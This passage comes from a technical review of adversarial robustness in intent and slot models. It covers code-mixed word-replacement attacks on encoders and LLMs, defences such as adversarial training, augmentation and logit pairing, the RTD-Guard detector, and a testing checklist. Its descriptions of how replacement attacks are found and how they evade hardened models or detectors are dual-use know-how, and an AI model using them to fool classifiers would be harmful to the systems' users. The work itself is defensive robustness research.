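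The newest models with published scores on mixed-language text appear to be Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested them on seven tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and toxicity, in English mixed with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil and written entirely in Latin letters. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English, 63.4% at the lightest level of mixing and 61.2% at the heaviest. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 61.4%, 56.2% and 54.1%. The lightest and heaviest levels are nominally 25% and 75%, but the measured amount of mixing rose only from 25% to 36%, which may be why the scores changed so little between them. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical scores in every column of the results table, which is unlikely for three different models, so the other rows deserve some caution too.

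None of the seven tasks involves intents or slots. The closest task is in *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), where GPT-4o marked names in Hindi–English text with an F1 of 60.1 from instructions alone and 76.0 after seeing one example. That test had no English version, so it can't show how much mixing the languages lowered the scores. Nobody appears to have published intent or slot scores on code-switched requests for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash or any later frontier model, and the 2021 scores of fine-tuned encoders can't be used to predict how these models would perform.

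Das and colleagues prompted language models to answer in the same mixture of languages as the input, but Claude Opus 4.6 reverted to English in about 36% of its answers and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 45%. If the models also put slot values into English, an exact-match score would count many correctly understood requests as failures.

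## Training models to withstand word replacement

A developer who knows which word replacements break a model can add similar ones to its training data. The model may then handle replacements better in general, or only the kinds it has seen, and it may get worse at ordinary requests.

### Masked-word training on mixed requests

Birshert and Artemova trained their encoders on mixed-language text before training them to predict intents and slots:

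1. Take the English training requests and one of the other six languages. Replace each English word, with a probability of 0.5, with whatever the aligner matched to it in the translated request.
2. Do this for all six languages. This produced six sets of 4,884 requests, or 29,304 in total.
3. Select 15% of the tokens at random and train the encoder to predict them from the rest. Hide 80% of the selected tokens, swap 10% for random ones and leave 10% as they are.
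4. Put the encoder into a joint model and train it on the usual labelled requests.

For example, "show flights from boston" might become "zeige flights von boston". If the program hides "flights", the encoder has to recover it from a mixture of German and English. Birshert and Artemova call this adversarial pre-training, although the program chooses the replacements at random rather than through an attack.

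Under both attacks, semantic accuracy roughly doubled for the English-only models and rose by about 15% in relative terms for the models trained on all seven languages. Applied to the earlier averages, these gains would raise the English-only models from 5% to about 10% under the word-level attack and from 10% to about 20% under the phrase-level attack. The seven-language models would rise from 14% to about 16% and from 35% to about 40%, respectively. Birshert and Artemova's abstract describes the protected performance as "at a comparable level with monolingual data", but 40% is less than half of the 83% that the seven-language models scored on unaltered requests.

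Training to withstand word replacement slightly reduced the seven-language models' performance on unaltered requests. The English-only models lost some intent accuracy in Japanese and Chinese and gained a little in the other languages. Their slot scores fell with m-BERT and rose with XLM-RoBERTa.

Part of the gain may come from ordinary adaptation to the subject and the languages. The English-only models had learned about flight requests only in English, and masked-word training then exposed their encoders to thousands of half-translated ones. Plain translations might have taught them much of the same vocabulary. The seven-language models had already trained on those translations and gained much less. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because mixed text may simply help weaker models more. Birshert and Artemova don't report a control that uses the same masked-word training on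 unmixed translations.

They also made little use of their data. Their program works out slot labels for each mixed request and then discards them, although the labelled requests could have gone straight into the joint model's training set. In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta and colleagues used misspelt text to compare masked-word training with training on labelled requests. Masked-word training on misspelt books and Wikipedia articles raised BERT's slot F1 on misspelt ATIS requests from 86.5 to 86.8. Adding misspelt requests to the labelled training data raised it to 94.6.

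### Code-mixed adversarial training

In standard adversarial training, a developer attacks the model on its own training set and trains it on the results, which takes many queries. Tan and Joty use code-mixed adversarial training, which needs fewer. They count how often each language supplied a replacement in their successful attacks. For each training sentence, they randomly draw two languages, weighted by those counts, translate the sentence into both, and replace each phrase with a translation with probability 0.5. They make nine mixed versions of every example and train for one pass instead of ten, so the number of training steps stays about the same.

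They also trained a model on the same translations without mixing them, the control that Birshert and Artemova lacked. The table shows the base XLM-RoBERTa model's accuracy on sentence pairs. The old adversarial examples are those the attack found against the model trained only on English.

| Training data | Unaltered | Old adversarial examples | New attack, all languages | New attack, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
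| English | 74.06% | 3.53% | 3.53% | 38.54% |
| English and plain translations | 77.25% | 29.44% | 7.04% | 50.53% |
| English and mixed sentences | 77.10% | 50.21% | 12.63% | 58.58% |

Plain translations produced 26 of the 47 points gained on the old examples and 12 of the 20 points gained under the Swahili attack. Mixing then raised the scores considerably further and barely hurt performance on unaltered sentences. If the same proportions held for flight requests, about half of Birshert and Artemova's gain would come from ordinary adaptation, but this is only a guess because their method and task differ.

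Some of the benefit also carried over to Filipino, which was missing from the extra training data. Under an attack with Filipino words, accuracy was 37.0% after training on English, 44.4% with translations and 49.1% with mixed sentences.

### Attacking the hardened model again

The hardened model seems to solve half the problem when tested on the old examples. Under a new attack in all the languages, its score fell to 12.63%, which erased about four fifths of the apparent gain.

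The old examples target only the original model's weaknesses, so a different model can do better on them without being more robust. Tan and Joty trained another model with a method meant to remove signs of the language from the encoder's vectors. Accuracy on the old examples rose from 3.5% to 33.5%, but on unaltered sentences it fell from 74.1% to 51.9%. Under a new attack with Swahili words, the model scored 16.0%, less than half the score of the model with no defence.

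Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, also attacked their models after hardening them. They trained Bangla sentiment classifiers on several kinds of altered text. BAE still fooled classifiers trained on the widest mix on 51.7% of the texts they had originally classified correctly, compared with 56.2% for classifiers trained on paraphrases alone. They also attacked one classifier that lacked this training, but used their own three attacks instead of BAE, so neither figure shows how much the training helped. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of training data. Averaged over the training methods, BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT.

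### Adding altered requests with their labels

Krishnan and colleagues made five mixed-language copies of every English request in MultiATIS++, translating each slot value as a unit. They trained a joint m-BERT model on the originals and the copies, then tested it in eight languages left out of the mixing. Average intent accuracy rose from 84.4% to 87.9%, and slot F1 from 89.4 to 91.0. Hindi intent accuracy rose the most, from 73.5% to 85.4%, while German stayed at 94.5%.

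Translating whole chunks worked better than translating single words. In a model trained for slots alone, word-by-word mixing raised F1 from 88.9 to 89.3, and chunk mixing raised it to 90.5. The main drawback was the added time, since making the mixed copies took about five hours and training took 67 minutes instead of 12. They give no scores for English, so the effect on the original language is unknown. They also ran no attack and tested only unmixed requests, so the gains are evidence of better transfer between languages rather than of robustness to replaced words.

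Sengupta and colleagues trained one model on all the kinds of noise in their tests at once. For the synonyms, a program looked up candidates in WordNet and kept the one that a small language model found most fluent. These are the BERT model's scores on ATIS, with the change from ordinary training in brackets:

| Test requests | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.5% (−0.4) | 94.5 (0.0) |
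| Synonyms | 91.7% (+14.9) | 90.5 (−0.5) |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% (+13.6) | 89.4 (−0.4) |
| Abbreviations | 89.2% (+3.7) | 92.0 (+14.0) |
| Misspellings | 98.0% (+0.6) | 95.0 (+8.5) |
| All capitals | 98.3% (+26.1) | 94.9 (+72.2) |

Sengupta and colleagues report an average slot gain of 14.4 points on the altered sets, but more than 70% of it comes from changes in capitalization. Without those, the average gain is below 5 points. On synonyms, the training fixed most of the intent errors but did not improve slot tagging. It also lowered performance on unaltered requests, most clearly on SNIPS, where slot F1 fell from 97.0 to 95.8.

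Training on one kind of rewording can help with another. Training on paraphrases alone raised intent accuracy on the synonym test to 91.8%, slightly higher than the 90.5% reached by training on synonyms. Sengupta and colleagues think this is partly because the synonyms from WordNet differ from those the annotators wrote.

Liu and colleagues found much less transfer with LAUG, their toolkit for altering requests. They trained BERT on the original MultiWOZ data and an equal amount of altered data, divided evenly among LAUG's four kinds of alteration. Average F1 on the altered test sets rose from 86.95 to 91.06, while F1 on unaltered requests barely changed, from 93.40 to 93.32. On the word-change test, F1 rose from 90.96 to 92.23. When they left word changes out of the training data, F1 on that test was 90.94, so the other three kinds of alteration had not improved it.

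The gain on real speech was similar in size, from 65.22 to 69.12, but the model still scored 24 points lower than on unaltered text. On these recordings, errors involving unfamiliar wording fell only from 21 to 20. More augmentation of the same kind probably wouldn't fix this, because BERT's scores on the altered sets stopped improving once the altered data reached about half the size of the original data.

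### Logit pairing

Augmentation treats a paraphrase as one more training example. Logit pairing also trains the model to give a request and its paraphrase similar logits, which are the raw scores that the output layers turn into probabilities. Einolghozati and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{i,k}\Big(d\big(I^{(i)}, \tilde{I}^{(i)}_k\big) + \sum_s d\big(S^{(i)}_s, \tilde{S}^{(i)}_{k,s}\big)\Big).$$

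$I^{(i)}$ holds the intent logits for request $i$, and $\tilde{I}^{(i)}_k$ those for its $k$-th paraphrase. $S_s$ and $\tilde{S}_s$ are the logits for a slot that appears in both the request and the paraphrase, $d$ is the mean squared difference, $P$ is the number of pairs, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Suppose there are two intents, with logits of 6 and 1 for a request and 4 and 2 for its paraphrase. The mean squared difference is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so this pair adds 0.025 to the loss before division by $P$. Training therefore pulls the logits together even though the model predicts the same intent for both.

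Einolghozati and colleagues made the paraphrases by translating requests into Czech or Spanish and back. They copied each intent label from the original request and used their existing model to label the slots, so the new model can learn the old one's mistakes. The table shows semantic accuracy. The last column covers the test paraphrases from a different generator, a network trained to reproduce requests.

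| Training | Unaltered | All paraphrase sets, average | Different generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.1% | 29.2% | 32.8% |
| Augmentation | 86.4% | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| Pairing, Spanish only | 84.7% | 37.2% | 31.7% |
| Augmentation and pairing | 83.6% | 41.3% | 32.6% |

Augmentation raised scores by 11.1 points on the paraphrases and lowered them by 0.7 on unaltered requests. Adding pairing raised the paraphrase score by one more point, with a further drop of 2.8 on unaltered requests. Pairing also eliminated the improvement on paraphrases from the different generator, so the model may have adapted mostly to the style of the translation systems.

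If a share $q$ of real requests are as hard as the paraphrases and the rest are like the unaltered ones, augmentation raises overall accuracy when $11.1q > 0.7(1-q)$, which means $q$ is above about 6%. For augmentation with pairing, the threshold is about 22%.

Even these gains are probably overestimates. Einolghozati and colleagues selected the test paraphrases because they changed the original model's predicted intent, and did not select new ones against the hardened models. When Sengupta and colleagues added pairing to their own mixture of noise on ATIS, the average intent gain fell from 8.3 points to 5.9 and the slot gain from 14.4 to 11.9. Neither study gives developers much reason to prefer pairing to plain augmentation.

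### Small shifts in the word vectors

Joint adversarial training avoids the problem of choosing replacement words, because it alters the vectors that represent the words. For each training request, Cao and colleagues compute the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of the joint loss with respect to those vectors and shift them by

$$\boldsymbol{\eta} = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert},$$

a step of fixed length $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. They then train the model on the original and shifted versions together, with the same labels. No word changes, so the BIO labels need no repair.

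Cao and colleagues add a term to the training loss to keep the shift from affecting either the intent loss or the slot loss far more than the other. The term is the difference between the two losses' relative increases. If the shift raises the intent loss from 0.10 to 0.12 (20%) and the slot loss from 1.00 to 1.80 (80%), the term is 0.60.

This method did not reduce semantic accuracy on unaltered ATIS requests. BERT's accuracy went from 88.6% to 88.7%, and a smaller recurrent model's rose from 80.5% to 84.6%. BERT improved modestly on misspelt requests. With one misspelling in a slot value and another in its context, its slot F1 rose from 0.673 to 0.701, still far below the 0.960 on unaltered requests. The method makes training slower because each step needs an extra gradient calculation.

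Cao and colleagues didn't test word replacement. Replacing a word with a synonym or translation moves its vector much further than the small shifts they used, so robustness to those shifts may not carry over. With BERT, they also applied the shift at the final layer instead of the input, so most of the network didn't process the shifted vectors.

### Newer work on intents

The more recent defences tested on intent classification do not cover slot tagging. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* guides a classifier's training with estimates of how much each word matters to an intent. Its tests replace keywords in a request and also add keywords from a different intent.

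*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) suggests that training itself can create a weakness. The researchers disguised mathematics problems as programming requests at three levels, from changing the vocabulary to changing the genre. Small classifiers trained on the internal vectors of two Qwen3 models lost accuracy sharply, while methods that needed no training kept some accuracy at the two easier levels. The trained classifiers had learned to associate programming vocabulary with programming requests, so adding that vocabulary made them more likely to choose the wrong answer. When asked directly, GPT-5-Nano had an accuracy of 93%, 64% and 34% at the three levels.

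As of December 2026, no defence published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested against a loss-guided word-replacement attack on a model that predicts both intents and slots. The certified methods described earlier cover classifiers but not slot taggers.

### Detecting altered requests

A developer can also leave the model alone and try to catch altered inputs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, do this with ELECTRA, a language model whose pretraining included spotting words that another model had replaced. Their detector works in four steps:

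1. ELECTRA estimates, for each token, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the classifier on the original text and the masked one, and squares the change in the probability of the class predicted for the original text.
4. It flags the text if the result is above a threshold, usually 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

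In one example, an attack on a technology story replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier labeled it world news with a probability of 0.54. After masking, the classifier assigned technology a probability of 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for world news. The probability of world news therefore fell by at least 0.50. The square of that change is at least 0.25, so the detector flags the text.

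The detector caught between 96.3% and 100% of adversarial examples from four attacks on English news and reviews, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 10% of unaltered texts. It needs only two queries to the classifier. But most requests to an assistant are honest, so even a good detector would mostly flag honest users. If one request in a thousand were an attack and the detector caught 97.5% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, about 99 of every 100 flags would be false alarms.

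Short requests would probably make this worse. Masking five words removes more than half of a nine-word flight request, but only about 11% of a news text of the median length, 44 words. The detector also measures the probability of only one class, so a tester would have to extend it to detect an attack that changes only a slot label.

People who mix languages are especially likely to be flagged. Zhu and colleagues say that the detector doesn't yet work reliably across languages, and in their printed examples the tokens masked as suspicious include part of "leiter", the German for "leader". Suppose a bilingual user types "show me vuelos to boston", and the classifier correctly predicts "flight" with a probability of 0.95. If ELECTRA picks out "vuelos" and masking it lowers the probability to 0.40, the squared change is 0.30 and the detector flags the request. The probability changes so much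 because the classifier relied on the Spanish word to make the correct prediction. An assistant that rejected flagged requests could therefore turn away bilingual users whose requests it had classified correctly.

Zhu and colleagues used a standard collection of adversarial examples that earlier researchers had made against classifiers with no detector. An attacker who could also query the detector might look for replacements that ELECTRA rates as natural, so a detector, like a hardened model, needs to be tested against a new attack designed for it.

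### An order of work for developers

1. Set aside unaltered requests, naturally varied requests and, if bilingual speakers use the assistant, requests they wrote themselves. Keep all of these out of training.
2. Attack the current model, have people check the labels, and sort the remaining failures into intent errors and slot errors. Synonyms in the training data may fix the intent errors without helping the slots.
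3. Train a control model with ordinary labelled requests in the languages users speak. If this closes most of the gap, the problem was missing data.
4. Add altered requests with their labels, translating slot values as units. Start with about half as many as there are originals. Give this model and the control the same number of training steps, and train each of them several times with different random seeds.
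5. Run a new search against every version, with the same candidates and query limit. Include one kind of attack that contributed nothing to the training data. Use the old adversarial examples only to check that known errors haven't come back.
6. Compare the gain with the loss on unaltered requests, using logs to estimate how often users write the harder kind. Set a separate limit for errors that cost users money.
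7. If a detector still seems useful, measure its false alarms on the bilingual speakers' requests first. Use its flags to choose requests for people to review, and let the assistant answer as usual.
8. Repeat the attack whenever the encoder, the training data or the list of intents changes.
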